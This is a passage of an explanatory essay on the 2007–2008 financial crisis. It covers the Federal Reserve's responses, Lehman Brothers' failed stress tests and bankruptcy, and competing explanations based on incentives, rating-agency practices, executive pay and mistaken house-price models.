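On 16 August Bernanke told colleagues that there was "a certain amount of panic" and a danger of a downward spiral. The Federal Reserve first cut the discount rate by half a point to 5.75 per cent and let banks borrow for thirty days at a time. It also arranged for four large banks to take what it called symbolic loans, since a bank that borrows from the central bank risks looking weak. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007) of 17 August said that the risks to growth had "increased appreciably", ten days after the committee had predicted steady expansion.

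Bernanke did not want to cut the main interest rate until economic data clearly justified it, partly to avoid any impression of a bailout. The committee cut it by half a point in September, after the government reported that employment had fallen in August. Between mid-August and mid-September, the extra interest that banks charged each other for unsecured loans had risen from 0.1 to 0.85 percentage points. Interest rates on loans between banks change daily, but employment figures describe a month that has already ended, so waiting for economic data meant giving up some of the earliest warning available.

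By December the committee had cut rates at three meetings running. It also created the Term Auction Facility to auction loans of about a month to banks, and arranged to supply dollars through the European Central Bank. Its staff still forecast that the economy would avoid a recession, although one began that month. But Janet Yellen, president of the San Francisco Fed, said that events had severely shaken her hope that the turmoil would fade without serious damage. Geithner argued that a deep and long recession was increasingly likely, and that policy should aim to reduce that risk even though the milder forecast might be right. This was a good way to use an uncertain warning, because officials could act on it without first agreeing on the forecast.

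Banks were by then writing down the value of their mortgage securities. A write-down reduces a bank's capital by the full amount of the loss, and a central bank loan does not restore it. If losses have cut a bank's capital from $4 to $1, borrowing $10 raises its assets and debts equally and leaves its capital at $1. Kacperczyk and Schnabl observe that policymakers treated the events of August 2007 as a lack of liquidity, which ordinary central bank lending can remedy, and the events after Lehman's bankruptcy as a lack of solvency. The write-downs were evidence during the first episode that a solvency problem was already developing.

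Only supervisors and the banks' boards could do much about capital at that stage. Supervisors could have pressed banks to sell new shares or stop paying dividends. They could also have refused permission to expand, but Appelbaum reports that, as the housing market deteriorated, the Federal Reserve approved acquisitions by Citigroup, Bank of America and National City, which were all heavily exposed to subprime mortgages. Poole argued in 2013 that only action on subprime lending in 2004 to 2006 would have changed the outcome. He may be right about the bad loans, which had already been made by the autumn of 2007, but the amount of capital banks held against them could still be changed.

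### The rescue of Bear Stearns

In March 2008 short-term lenders pulled their funding from Bear Stearns. The Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase acquire the firm, which spared its creditors a bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which lent overnight, against mortgage securities and other collateral, to investment banks and other firms that trade directly with it. The investment banks had depended on the same kind of short-term funding as the conduits, and for the first time in the crisis they had a standing lender when private lenders left.

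The intervention achieved its immediate purpose. Kacperczyk and Schnabl found that Bear Stearns's failure had little effect on the commercial paper market, and by the middle of 2008 the larger conduits could sell paper again. By then the Federal Reserve had lowered its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points, to 2 per cent.

The Federal Reserve's support also changed what market prices meant. In June Dudley told the committee that the four remaining independent investment banks still had depressed share prices, but that insurance against their default cost much less than in mid-March. He thought the new facility and the Federal Reserve's part in the Bear Stearns deal were both important reasons for the difference. Creditors expected to be repaid even though shareholders expected further losses. Someone looking only at the price of default insurance could not have told a sound bank from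 a weak one that the authorities seemed likely to rescue.

### The six months before Lehman's bankruptcy

The June meeting, recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on June 24–25, 2008*, took place about twelve weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. Dudley began by saying markets had become more resilient to bad news. Banks were paying a smaller premium to borrow for one or three months, and the self-reinforcing falls of early March had largely stopped. Rising oil and food prices had revived worries about inflation, and traders expected the committee to raise interest rates by about 1.25 percentage points over the following year.

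He also described a good deal of damage. Regional banks were setting aside much more for bad loans. Rating agencies had downgraded the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, and MBIA might have to pay out $2.9 billion and hand over up to $4.5 billion more in collateral. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS had all bought protection from the two insurers and faced new write-downs because of the downgrades.

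Lehman, which had just reported a much larger quarterly loss than investors expected, was "under the most stress" of the investment banks. Its short-term lenders had nevertheless kept lending, and many told the Federal Reserve that the new lending facility was critical to that decision. Officials therefore knew that Lehman was the weakest of these banks and that its funding depended on the facility. Dudley said that the Federal Reserve had told dealers to treat the facility as a backstop. He expected borrowing from it to drop sharply within days, once JPMorgan had completed its purchase of Bear Stearns and Bank of America had bought Countrywide, a large mortgage lender.

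He was right that low borrowing would be a good sign in one sense, because it would mean private lenders had stayed, but it could not show how Lehman would fare if they left. The market briefing at the committee's meeting on 5 August described the mood as slightly better than a few weeks before. It also described the underlying news from financial firms as bleak and reported little conviction that their shares had reached bottom.

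#### The stress tests

Officials had tried to find out how Lehman would cope without its lenders. After Bear Stearns collapsed, staff from the New York Fed and the SEC, which was Lehman's main regulator, began to monitor the firm daily on site. The SEC left the New York Fed to design tougher tests of whether Lehman could survive a run.

A liquidity stress test assumes that lenders refuse to renew some of a firm's loans over a certain period, then compares the cash the firm would need with the cash it could raise. For example, a firm might have borrowed $160 billion overnight and hold a $40 billion reserve of cash and securities it can sell quickly. If the test assumes that a fifth of the lending disappears and that the firm cannot sell the returned collateral in time, the firm needs $32 billion and passes. If it has already pledged a third of the reserve elsewhere, it has only about $27 billion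 available and fails.

The New York Fed wrote two test scenarios, called "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light". Lehman failed both, according to the bankruptcy examiner's report, quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010). The New York Fed then drew up new assumptions. Courthouse News, covering later congressional testimony, reported three failed tests in all.

Officials may have had good reasons to revise the assumptions, since the first scenarios were new and a test that any investment bank would fail would reveal little about Lehman in particular. But Lehman failed both the milder and the harsher scenario, and it failed again afterwards. Repeated failure under different assumptions is stronger evidence than one bad result, even though none of the tests could predict whether a run would happen. Together with what Dudley reported in June, the results implied that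 Lehman's survival depended on keeping the confidence of lenders who were relying on the Federal Reserve.

No one had agreed what would follow from the test results. In April 2010 the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on the examiner's findings and published the record as *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010). Anton Valukas, the examiner, said in testimony reported by Courthouse News that the SEC could have used its supervision programme to compel Lehman to act. Mary Schapiro, who became the SEC's chairman after the collapse, conceded that it could have pushed its authority further. She called the programme badly designed and said it had never had enough staff. Bernanke said the Federal Reserve did not supervise Lehman and had only the "nuclear option" of letting it fail.

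That division of labour partly explains the inaction. The New York Fed had the expertise to design the tests and could lend money, but it had no authority to give Lehman orders. The SEC had that authority but relied on another agency to assess how serious the danger was. Neither had to decide beforehand what it would do if Lehman failed.

Valukas also found that Lehman had reported $41 billion of liquidity shortly before its bankruptcy without disclosing that more than $15 billion of it was encumbered, meaning others already had a claim on it. The usable amount was therefore less than $26 billion. A test that relied on the reported figure would have overstated the usable reserve by more than 50%.

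#### Whether Lehman had enough capital

Besides their liquidity problems, investment banks had lost capital in write-downs. In the first half of 2008 they were selling new shares to replace it, and they were shrinking. The ratio of assets to capital fell sharply at Lehman, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in the second quarter. At the June meeting Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, asked whether these figures were reliable. Dudley thought they were pretty good, because the calculation was just assets divided by equity.

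The leverage ratio was easy to calculate, but its accuracy depended on how the assets were valued. A bank that reports $600 billion of assets and $25 billion of capital has a ratio of 24 to 1. If its assets are worth 4 per cent less than reported, it has lost $24 billion and is barely solvent. If they are worth 5 per cent less, it has lost $30 billion and is insolvent. Two honest valuers can easily disagree by 5 per cent when mortgage securities and property hardly trade.

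Witnesses before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) disagreed in this way. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, insisted that there was "no capital hole" at the firm. Bernanke believed there was one. Barry Zubrow, chief risk officer of JPMorgan, Lehman's clearing bank, said that Lehman was solvent from a pure accounting standpoint but had financed its assets with a great deal of short-term debt. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said he still could not tell whether Lehman had been solvent.

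Lehman may therefore have had enough capital by its own valuations, but it did not have enough to persuade lenders to keep renewing the loans it needed every day. A regulator who waited for proof of insolvency would have waited until after the bankruptcy. The failed tests were a more practical reason to demand new capital or longer loans, since no one had to settle what every asset was worth.

Officials had serious reasons for caution. A public order to raise capital might have frightened lenders into leaving, and forced sales would have lowered the value of similar assets at other banks. Officials could have reduced the risk of frightening lenders by making the same demand of all four investment banks at once, or by setting private deadlines while lenders were still patient. Neither approach was certain to work, but both had a better chance in April or June than in September, when Lehman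 had fewer lenders left and less time to find a buyer.

### The last weekend and the dispute over the Federal Reserve's powers

On 10 September staff at the New York Fed drafted a plan for large Wall Street banks to explore joint funding for Lehman. From 12 to 14 September officials met the heads of these firms at the New York Fed and tried to arrange a private rescue. They failed, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

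The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with about $65 billion, announced losses on $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper and valued its shares at 97 cents instead of the usual dollar. Lehman's paper made up only about 1.2 per cent of the fund, but investors withdrew $10.8 billion that day and asked for about $28 billion more. Within a week institutions had taken more than $172 billion out of money market funds. The Treasury stopped the run on 19 September by guaranteeing the funds, and in October the Federal Reserve began buying commercial paper. As in August 2007, a small loss had made investors doubt a much larger group of assets they had regarded as cash.

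Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner have maintained that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully have lent enough to save Lehman. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that it could have. The officials' case depends heavily on the size of Lehman's capital shortfall. Bernanke told the FCIC that Geithner, Paulson and Christopher Cox, then chairman of the SEC, agreed with him that the shortfall was "just way too big".

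A secured lender can be safe even when the borrower is insolvent. Suppose a firm has assets of $600 billion and debts of $610 billion. If the central bank lends it $80 billion against $100 billion of its better assets, the central bank loses nothing unless those assets fall in value by more than a fifth. The firm's other creditors bear the $10 billion shortfall. So if the law requires only that the collateral cover the loan, the firm's insolvency is relevant but doesn't decide whether the central bank can lend. The Federal Reserve had also been lending to investment banks against collateral since March, so it had the power to lend to such firms.

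The officials have a stronger case on the size and quality of the loan. In a run, a firm may need to replace nearly all its short-term borrowing, and by then it has often pledged its best assets elsewhere. The central bank would have had to lend an uncertain amount against whatever remained, perhaps with no buyer in sight. If the collateral was likely to fall short, lending to Lehman would have been a gift to its other creditors. Deciding between the two sides requires knowing which assets Lehman could still pledge that weekend and what they were worth under stress. The testimony about solvency cannot establish this, and Dimon's uncertainty is a reason to distrust confident claims by either side.

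Whether a loan would have been lawful is also a separate question from whether it would have helped. Even a loan that could not have saved Lehman might have bought time for a sale or a slower closure. And if the officials were right that the law prevented them from lending, the same limits applied in March, so they had six months to ask Congress for new powers, demand changes at Lehman, or prepare other firms for its bankruptcy.

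The table lists the main signals and responses. Its last column is a judgement made with hindsight, but somebody at the time could have taken or asked for each step in it.

| Date | Signal | Official reading | Action taken | Action still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July to 7 August 2007 | Two Bear Stearns funds and American Home Mortgage fail; new subprime loans go bad faster | Moderate growth likely; inflation the main concern | Interest rate stays at 5.25% | Ask banks which vehicles they have guaranteed |
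| 9 to 10 August 2007 | BNP Paribas suspends three funds; lenders leave commercial paper | Markets short of cash; major diversified banks sound | Large short-term loans by European and American central banks | Dollar loans through other central banks; cuts in the discount rate and main rate |
| 16 to 17 August 2007 | Runs spread across paper programmes | Some panic; greater risk to growth | Discount rate cut to 5.75%; loans of up to 30 days | Cut the main rate; press banks to keep or raise capital |
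| September to December 2007 | About 40% of programmes in a run; banks write down securities | Staff forecast no recession; some officials fear a deep one | Three rate cuts; Term Auction Facility; dollars for Europe | Require new capital; refuse acquisitions by exposed banks |
| March 2008 | Short-term lenders abandon Bear Stearns | Danger of self-reinforcing falls | Assisted sale to JPMorgan; lending facility for investment banks | Demand capital from the other four; ask Congress for power over failing firms |
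| After March 2008 | Lehman fails three liquidity tests | Lehman could not withstand a run | New test assumptions; daily monitoring | Order Lehman to raise capital, lengthen its loans or find a buyer |
| June 2008 | Lehman reports an unexpectedly large loss | Weakest investment bank, but its lenders are patient | Continued reliance on the lending facility | Set private deadlines; prepare for bankruptcy |
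| 10 to 15 September 2008 | Lehman runs out of willing lenders | Capital hole too large for a lawful rescue loan | Attempt at a private rescue; bankruptcy | A secured loan to allow a sale or slower closure, if lawful (disputed) |

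## The view that pay and competition kept people from acting

By the time Lehman failed, bankers, rating analysts and officials had passed up many chances to reduce the danger. One explanation is that they would have lost money, clients or their jobs by acting. A banker who turned down profitable mortgage business in 2005 would have earned less that year. If he was right about the danger, most of the benefit would have gone to shareholders, creditors and taxpayers some years later. On this view, he could have understood a warning and still had little reason to act on it.

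### Hidden tail risk and herding

Rajan had set out a version of this argument at Jackson Hole, before the losses began. In the 1950s and 1960s, he wrote, regulation limited competition between banks, and bank managers earned a largely fixed salary. They gained little from a successful gamble, and a bad one might cause depositors to run, so they were extremely cautious. Modern fund managers earn more when their returns are high, especially compared with those of their rivals. They also earn fees on the money they look after, and investors in American mutual funds put money into successful funds much faster than they take it out of unsuccessful ones, so a manager gains more from a good year than he loses from a bad one.

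This kind of pay makes tail risk attractive to managers. Suppose a manager charges a $2 premium to insure against a $100 loss that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Before his fee, his investors gain $2 in a year without the loss and lose $98 in a year with it, so their expected gain is 0.98 × $2 − 0.02 × $98, which is zero. The manager takes a fifth of any gain and no share of any loss, so he receives 40 cents in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or about 39 cents a year on average. Because the trade itself makes nothing on average, that money comes from his investors. There is also a 90 per cent chance (0.98 to the fifth power) that five years pass without a loss that would expose the risk he is taking.

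He would even sell the cover for too little, because at a premium of $1 he still expects to earn about 20 cents a year, while his investors lose $1 a year on average before paying him. Rajan preferred to address this by having managers keep some of their own wealth in what they manage. In this example, a manager who cares only about his average income would have to own about 16 per cent of the fund before his share of its losses exceeded his fee.

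Investors could in principle detect this, but only by judging managers over much longer periods than pay schemes usually cover. Rajan's example was a group of American money market funds that used risky derivatives to raise returns. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 1994, some of these supposedly riskless funds came close to losing their investors' money, and their parent companies had to rescue them.

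Herding works differently, because managers can see the risk. A manager might believe that a market will rise by 10 per cent a year until it crashes, and that each year there is a 1 in 5 chance of a crash that takes 40 per cent of its value. The expected return is zero, so he would do better in safe bonds paying 4 per cent. But there is a 51 per cent chance that the market will not crash within three years. In that case, if he has moved to bonds, each $100 invested with him will have grown to about $112, while each $100 invested with his rivals will have grown to $133. Many of his clients will have left by then, and a crash in the fourth year will not bring back the fees he lost. If he stays in the market and it crashes, he can at least say that his rivals lost just as much.

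Rajan thought that new and unproven managers were more likely to hide tail risks and established ones more likely to herd. The two habits reinforce each other. Herding pushes prices further above what the assets are worth, which makes a sudden fall more likely. A manager exposed to that fall takes comfort from knowing that many others are exposed to it too.

Low interest rates strengthen both the incentive to take risks and the incentive to copy other investors. An insurer that has promised its customers 5 per cent a year cannot keep the promise with safe bonds that pay 3 per cent. Riskier assets give it a chance of doing so, and it has little reason to worry about how large its losses might be, since it would fail without them anyway. A hedge fund manager typically received 1 per cent of the fund's assets and a fifth of its returns above some minimum, often zero. On a $1 billion fund, the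 manager could earn about $22 million without taking any risk when safe assets paid 6 per cent, but only $12 million when they paid 1 per cent. Low rates also made it cheaper to borrow to enlarge a bet. And they raise the prices of houses and shares, which encourages investors to follow others into buying them.

The timing only loosely fits this last part of the theory. Subprime lending stayed close to its peak in 2006, even though interest rates had risen by then. Low rates may have started the boom, as Rajan suggested they could, but something else kept it going.

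### Competition between firms

Rajan did not expect banks to restrain the fund managers. Banks could sell most of the risk they created, so they had reason to supply whatever investors wanted. He gave risky "interest-only" mortgages as an example. Bank executives also had to answer for quarterly profits. A bank that held back some of its capacity to prepare for an unlikely crisis would fall behind its competitors while the boom lasted.

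In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, described this pressure to the *Financial Times*. He said that when the music stopped, in terms of liquidity, things would be complicated, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". The remark has come to stand for the whole mortgage boom, though he was talking about loans for corporate buyouts. *The Independent* pointed to the words "got to", which imply that he felt he had little choice. Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* records a blunter version from the financier George Soros in the film *Inside Job*. Soros added that the music had already stopped when Prince spoke. Prince left Citigroup in November 2007.

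His remark is good evidence against the idea that the heads of banks never imagined a loss of liquidity. He expected one at some point, but thought Citigroup had to keep lending until its rivals stopped. If it had stopped alone, other banks would probably have made many of the same loans, and the financial system would have been only slightly safer. But Citigroup itself would have been much safer, especially if it had also cut back its conduits and so had less to cover when lenders left. Competition is therefore a more convincing explanation for one bank's inability to prevent a crisis than for Citigroup's failure to do more to protect itself.

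The economist John Kay read Prince's remark differently, as a sociological metaphor for how people behave in groups. In *Bankers, like gangs, just get carried away*, Kay (2008) conceded that explanations based on skewed incentives have some merit, but noted that financial panics are older than both Wall Street bonuses and limited liability. This history does show that panics can happen without bonuses. It does less to weaken Rajan's point about herding, because bankers competed for clients and worried about falling behind long before anyone paid them in shares.

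### Rating agencies and the issuers who paid them

The rating agencies could also lose clients, because the banks that put CDOs together paid for the ratings and could go elsewhere if they disliked them. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how this worked. The offering documents often required a minimum rating for the sale to go ahead. The bank had free access to the agency's software, so it usually knew roughly what result the model would produce before it asked for a rating. It then discussed the assumptions with the agency's analysts. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

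Griffin and Tang obtained one large agency's records for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share that would have been rated AAA under the agency's model with the share that actually received that rating. The actual share was larger in 84 per cent of cases, and the difference averaged 12.1 per cent of the CDO. The difference was largest, at 26.8 percentage points, in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model, which averaged 42.6 per cent. In the top fifth, where the share under the model was about 85 per cent, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, quite different CDOs had AAA tranches of similar size.

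Griffin and Tang found that neither the manager's experience nor insurance or other protection for investors could explain the adjustments, though any of these might have been a good reason for an agency to depart from its model. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which suggests that the analysts were not correcting the model with better information.

Griffin and Tang found a second irregularity in the agency's standard for how often a AAA security should default. In the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Finance* (2012), they report that 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's own standard for AA, the next grade down. When both problems are taken into account, the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to BBB, the lowest grade that counts as investment quality. From about April 2007 most new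 CDOs met the proper standard, but the agency kept using the weaker one in its follow-up reports on older CDOs, which makes an innocent error harder to believe.

None of this establishes why the analysts made the adjustments. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had examined his firm and found no evidence that it had lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that the evidence of deliberate mishandling came mainly from a few embarrassing emails, out of more than two million that the SEC examined. Still, the adjustments mostly favored the issuers, who paid for the ratings, and were largest where the issuers needed the most help. This pattern is what one would expect if fees influenced the ratings, and it is harder to attribute to errors in the model, because the agency was overriding the model.

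### Richard Bowen's warnings at Citigroup

Richard Bowen was a chief underwriter in Citigroup's consumer lending business, which bought mortgages from other lenders and resold many of them. His job was to make sure the loans met the bank's standards. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about an earlier decision to buy "stated" loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. In the Commission's report, as quoted by Black (2015), Bowen recalled the reasoning as "hold our nose and start buying the stated product" to stay in business. This is close to Prince's argument, but it came from several levels below him at the bank.

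In mid-2006 Bowen discovered that more than 60 per cent of the mortgages his group was buying and reselling were defective, meaning that they fell short of Citigroup's standards or lacked required documents. By 2007 the share was above 80 per cent, according to The American Prospect. Accounts of his testimony differ on the type of loan. CBS News placed the loans in a subprime subsidiary, while EdgeProp described prime mortgages that Citigroup had sold to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other investors. If they were prime loans, the defects had spread well beyond the part of the market that worried officials. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an executive above Bowen was also overturning decisions by Bowen's underwriters to reject loans.

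He sent managers weekly messages about the problem and objected to the purchase of particular pools. On 3 November 2007 he emailed four senior people, including Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary. American Banker's *Citigroup Executive Warned of Subprime Risks* reported that he warned them of "breakdowns of internal controls" and of large losses that the bank might not have recognized. Bowen (2010) testified that he also asked for an investigation by officers from outside the consumer lending business, which was sensible because the people responsible for the purchases had an interest in the outcome.

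Citigroup reassigned Bowen, and he told the Commission that he had lost staff after sending his emails. He later signed a confidentiality agreement but still testified when the Commission called him in April 2010. Americans Who Tell the Truth, an organization that has painted his portrait, says that the Commission's staff forced him to remove material from his written testimony. Black says they cut ten pages, a third of it. In February 2011 the Commission authorized its chairman to send a memorandum and exhibits to the Attorney General, according to a resolution that Bowen has published on his website.

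The November 2007 email came too late to prevent much. Citigroup already owned or had guaranteed most of the assets it would lose money on, and the run on commercial paper had begun three months earlier. The 2006 messages are more important because the bank could still have stopped buying the loans then. According to Bowen, it went on to buy and sell more of them.

Most of the story comes from Bowen, though the email is available as an exhibit. He said at the hearing that he did not know whether any executive had acted on his warnings. Other Citigroup executives blamed unexpected economic events for the bank's losses and write-downs, which exceeded $100 billion. His treatment fits the incentive theory, because colleagues who saw it would have learned that reporting defects would hurt their careers. It does not show what his superiors thought. They may have cared more about volume than about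 losses, or they may have believed that rising house prices would protect the bank even from badly documented loans.

### The dispute over executives' pay

If pay was the problem, differences in pay should help to explain which banks did badly. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tested this on 95 American banks, including the large investment banks. It measured how much each chief executive, at the end of 2006, stood to gain from a 1 per cent rise in the bank's share price. It compared this with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for the bank's size, its market value relative to its book value, and its share performance in 2006.

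Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did worse for shareholders, although economists usually assume the opposite. A stake one standard deviation larger, or between four and five times as large, went with a return 9.6 percentage points lower and a 2008 return on equity 10.5 points lower. The result held when they excluded investment banks, but it was weaker when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank's shares. The evidence that larger stakes made things worse is therefore mixed, but there is no sign that they made things better. After accounting for other differences between banks, the study also found that those that paid large cash bonuses or gave their chiefs more options did not do worse.

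The chiefs also lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, with a median loss of $5.1 million. More than three quarters reported no share sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any chief hedging his holding. People who expected a crash would presumably have sold. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that poor alignment with shareholders could not be blamed for the crisis, and that the chiefs had probably taken risks they thought were good for shareholders and for themselves.

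Some commentators treated Bear Stearns and Lehman as the clearest examples, because the heads of both firms had lost more than $900 million on paper. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) replied that these losses were only part of the account, and used company filings to add up what the top five executives at each firm had taken out since 2000. The table gives their totals in millions of dollars at January 2009 prices, excluding salaries.

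| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of stock left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,462** | **1,014** |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| **Gain over the period** | **664** | **413** |

Neither firm took back bonuses when the profits they were based on turned into losses. Both firms generally made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received, but these executives had served for so long that some of their shares became free to sell every year. So they had a reason to care about the share price each year, even if a strategy that raised it also raised the chance of a disaster later.

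The two sets of figures are compatible because they start from different dates. Richard Fuld of Lehman lost $931 million measured from the share price peak of early 2007, but gained about $222 million measured from 2000. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, is a much weaker example for Bebchuk and colleagues. He took out $388 million but had begun with $360 million, so he gained only $28 million in nine years. The four executives below him together gained $636 million.

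Each of the two studies answers a narrower question than whether pay led executives to take risks at the expense of long-term shareholders, though Bhagat and Bolton (2011) present them as opposing positions on it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compare the results of banks with different incentives, so they cannot detect the effect of an incentive that nearly all the banks shared. Rajan's theory is largely about shared incentives, since it predicts that firms will copy one another. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's data also cover only the five highest-paid executives at each bank, not the traders or the people buying loans.

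An executive can also be loyal to shareholders without being prudent. Suppose a bank with $100 of assets and $4 of capital is offered an even chance of gaining or losing $10. The bet's expected value is zero. But the shareholders' $4 becomes $14 if the bank wins and zero if it loses, so on average they end up with $7. If the bank loses, its creditors or the taxpayer must cover the other $6. A chief executive loyal to the shareholders should therefore accept the bet. The finding that banks did worse when their chiefs had more at stake counts against the idea that executives cheated their shareholders, but it is consistent with the idea that pay encouraged more risk than was good for everyone else.

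Fahlenbrach and Stulz's argument assumes that share prices reflect a bank's long-term prospects. They also raise the possibility that investors were overvaluing fast growth. In that case, a chief executive who expanded more slowly might have lost his job, and he could have felt forced to invest in subprime securities even though his shareholders would have been better off without them. Prince described a very similar pressure.

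Bebchuk and colleagues can show that large losses in 2008 do not prove that executives had good incentives in 2004, but their evidence does not go much further. They studied two firms that failed, with no comparison group of firms that survived, and they do not know how much the executives would have earned from a safer strategy. They acknowledge that executives who kept so many shares had not foreseen the collapse, and that incentives to take excessive risk may have had no effect on people who did not notice the risk. Testing whether the executives noticed it would require evidence about what they believed, such as how they handled their own money when they bought houses.

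## The view that sincere people trusted wrong models

On 15 August 2005, twelve days before Rajan's speech at Jackson Hole, analysts at Lehman Brothers published estimates of what investors might lose on a pool of new subprime mortgages. They considered five paths for house prices and gave each a probability. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, a 2012 paper by the Federal Reserve economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen, reprinted the figures as evidence that people in the mortgage business were wrong about house prices rather than dishonest about risk.

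| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| (No name) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

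Losses of 1 to 6 per cent were normal for subprime pools, and at that level even the lower-rated tranches would make money. Flat house prices would wipe out the lowest-rated tranches, and a meltdown would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated ones. The analysts knew what a fall in prices would do, but they thought the chance of a fall was only 1 in 20.

The expected loss, weighted by these probabilities, is 6.0 per cent. If we swap only the probabilities of the base case and the meltdown, it rises to 11.2 per cent. The analysts could have reached a much gloomier conclusion with the same loans and the same model of how borrowers behave.

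Their loss estimates held up fairly well. By 2012 JPMorgan expected losses of about 22 per cent on deals made up largely of loans from the same half-year, after house prices had fallen much further than in the meltdown scenario. That scenario's three years at minus 5 per cent compound to a fall of 14 per cent, less than half of what the Case-Shiller index eventually recorded. The analysts' five probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so they gave no weight to a fall that large.

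The base case would have looked cautious to someone who remembered only the previous five years, when national house prices had risen faster every year than it assumed. It looks optimistic against Shiller's calculation that prices rose by less than 1 per cent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

### Beliefs or incentives

Foote and colleagues argue that distorted beliefs caused the crisis, not distorted incentives. They reject the popular account in which insiders sold bad loans to investors who didn't understand them. Issuers labelled loans made without proof of income, and many investors bought them knowing this. Buyers could also follow each month's payments on every loan in a pool.

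Such purchases make sense for someone who expects prices to rise. Suppose a lender advances the full $200,000 price of a house, the borrower defaults after two years, and repossessing and selling the house costs 15 per cent of its value. If prices have risen by 11 per cent a year, the lender recovers about $209,000, enough to cover the loan. If prices have stayed flat, it recovers $170,000 and loses 15 per cent. If they have fallen by 5 per cent a year, it recovers about $153,000 and loses 23 per cent. The borrower's income therefore matters a great deal to the lender if prices stay flat or fall, but hardly at all if they rise this quickly.

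The popular account also has to explain why investors did not protect themselves. Someone who cannot check the mileage of a used car offers less for it or walks away. Investors who distrusted mortgage lenders should have done the same, and the market should have shrunk, but it grew enormously. Investors also had plenty of notice that lenders might be careless with loans they meant to sell, since a housing journalist had made that complaint in 1990. This argument is good when applied to professional investors who studied the loans, but weaker for those who looked only at the rating, because they did not know there was anything to check.

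The end of low early payments did not cause most defaults. Only 12 per cent of borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 had a higher payment when they first fell behind than when they took out the loan. That counts against the idea that lenders designed the loans to fail. The loans may still have been unsound, because a borrower in difficulty could sell or refinance only while the house was worth more than the debt.

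The firms closest to the business also lost the most. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into the two hedge funds that failed in July 2007. The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, who made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities. His team had noticed that house prices, after inflation, rose 1.4 per cent a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7 per cent a year over the next five years. They concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40 per cent to return to trend. (The two growth rates alone imply a fall of about a quarter.)

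Foote and colleagues use the losses to question a reform that Congress adopted after the crisis, which makes lenders keep 5 per cent of the risk on certain mortgages. Such a rule will not restrain lenders who don't believe the risk exists. Lenders made $791 billion of subprime loans in 2006 and 2007. If they had kept 5 per cent of that, about $40 billion, they would have lost $14 billion in total at a loss rate of 35 per cent. Eight firms each lost more than that without any such rule.

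However, a bank's losses are weak evidence of what its employees believed, because employees kept their earlier bonuses. Their personal investments, such as those of the Bear Stearns executives, are better evidence.

The Lehman estimates raise a more serious difficulty because Lehman made money by selling mortgage securities. Its analysts could not easily have understated the loss figures, since customers could compare them with the record of older loans. But nobody could check the probability the analysts assigned to a nationwide fall in house prices, so wishful thinking was easiest in the estimate they got most wrong.

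JPMorgan's analysts showed a similar pattern. Their reports on house prices from December 2006 to March 2007 all had "stabilization" in the title. The September 2007 report was called "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation), and the November one began with "UGLY!". Analysts trying to deceive their customers would have had little reason to make predictions that the next month's data could disprove. It seems more likely that they believed what they wrote, and that working for a bank that profited from mortgages made them slower to doubt it.

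### How a safe security can depend on one assumption

The Lehman analysts could at least say what would happen if house prices fell, while the people who assessed CDOs mostly could not, because their models left house prices out. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows why this omission mattered, starting with two bonds.

Suppose a bank pools two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with a probability of 10 per cent, nothing. The bank sells two claims of $1 each on the pool. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so the bank has made a fairly safe security out of two risky ones. If the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10 per cent of the time and is no safer than either bond.

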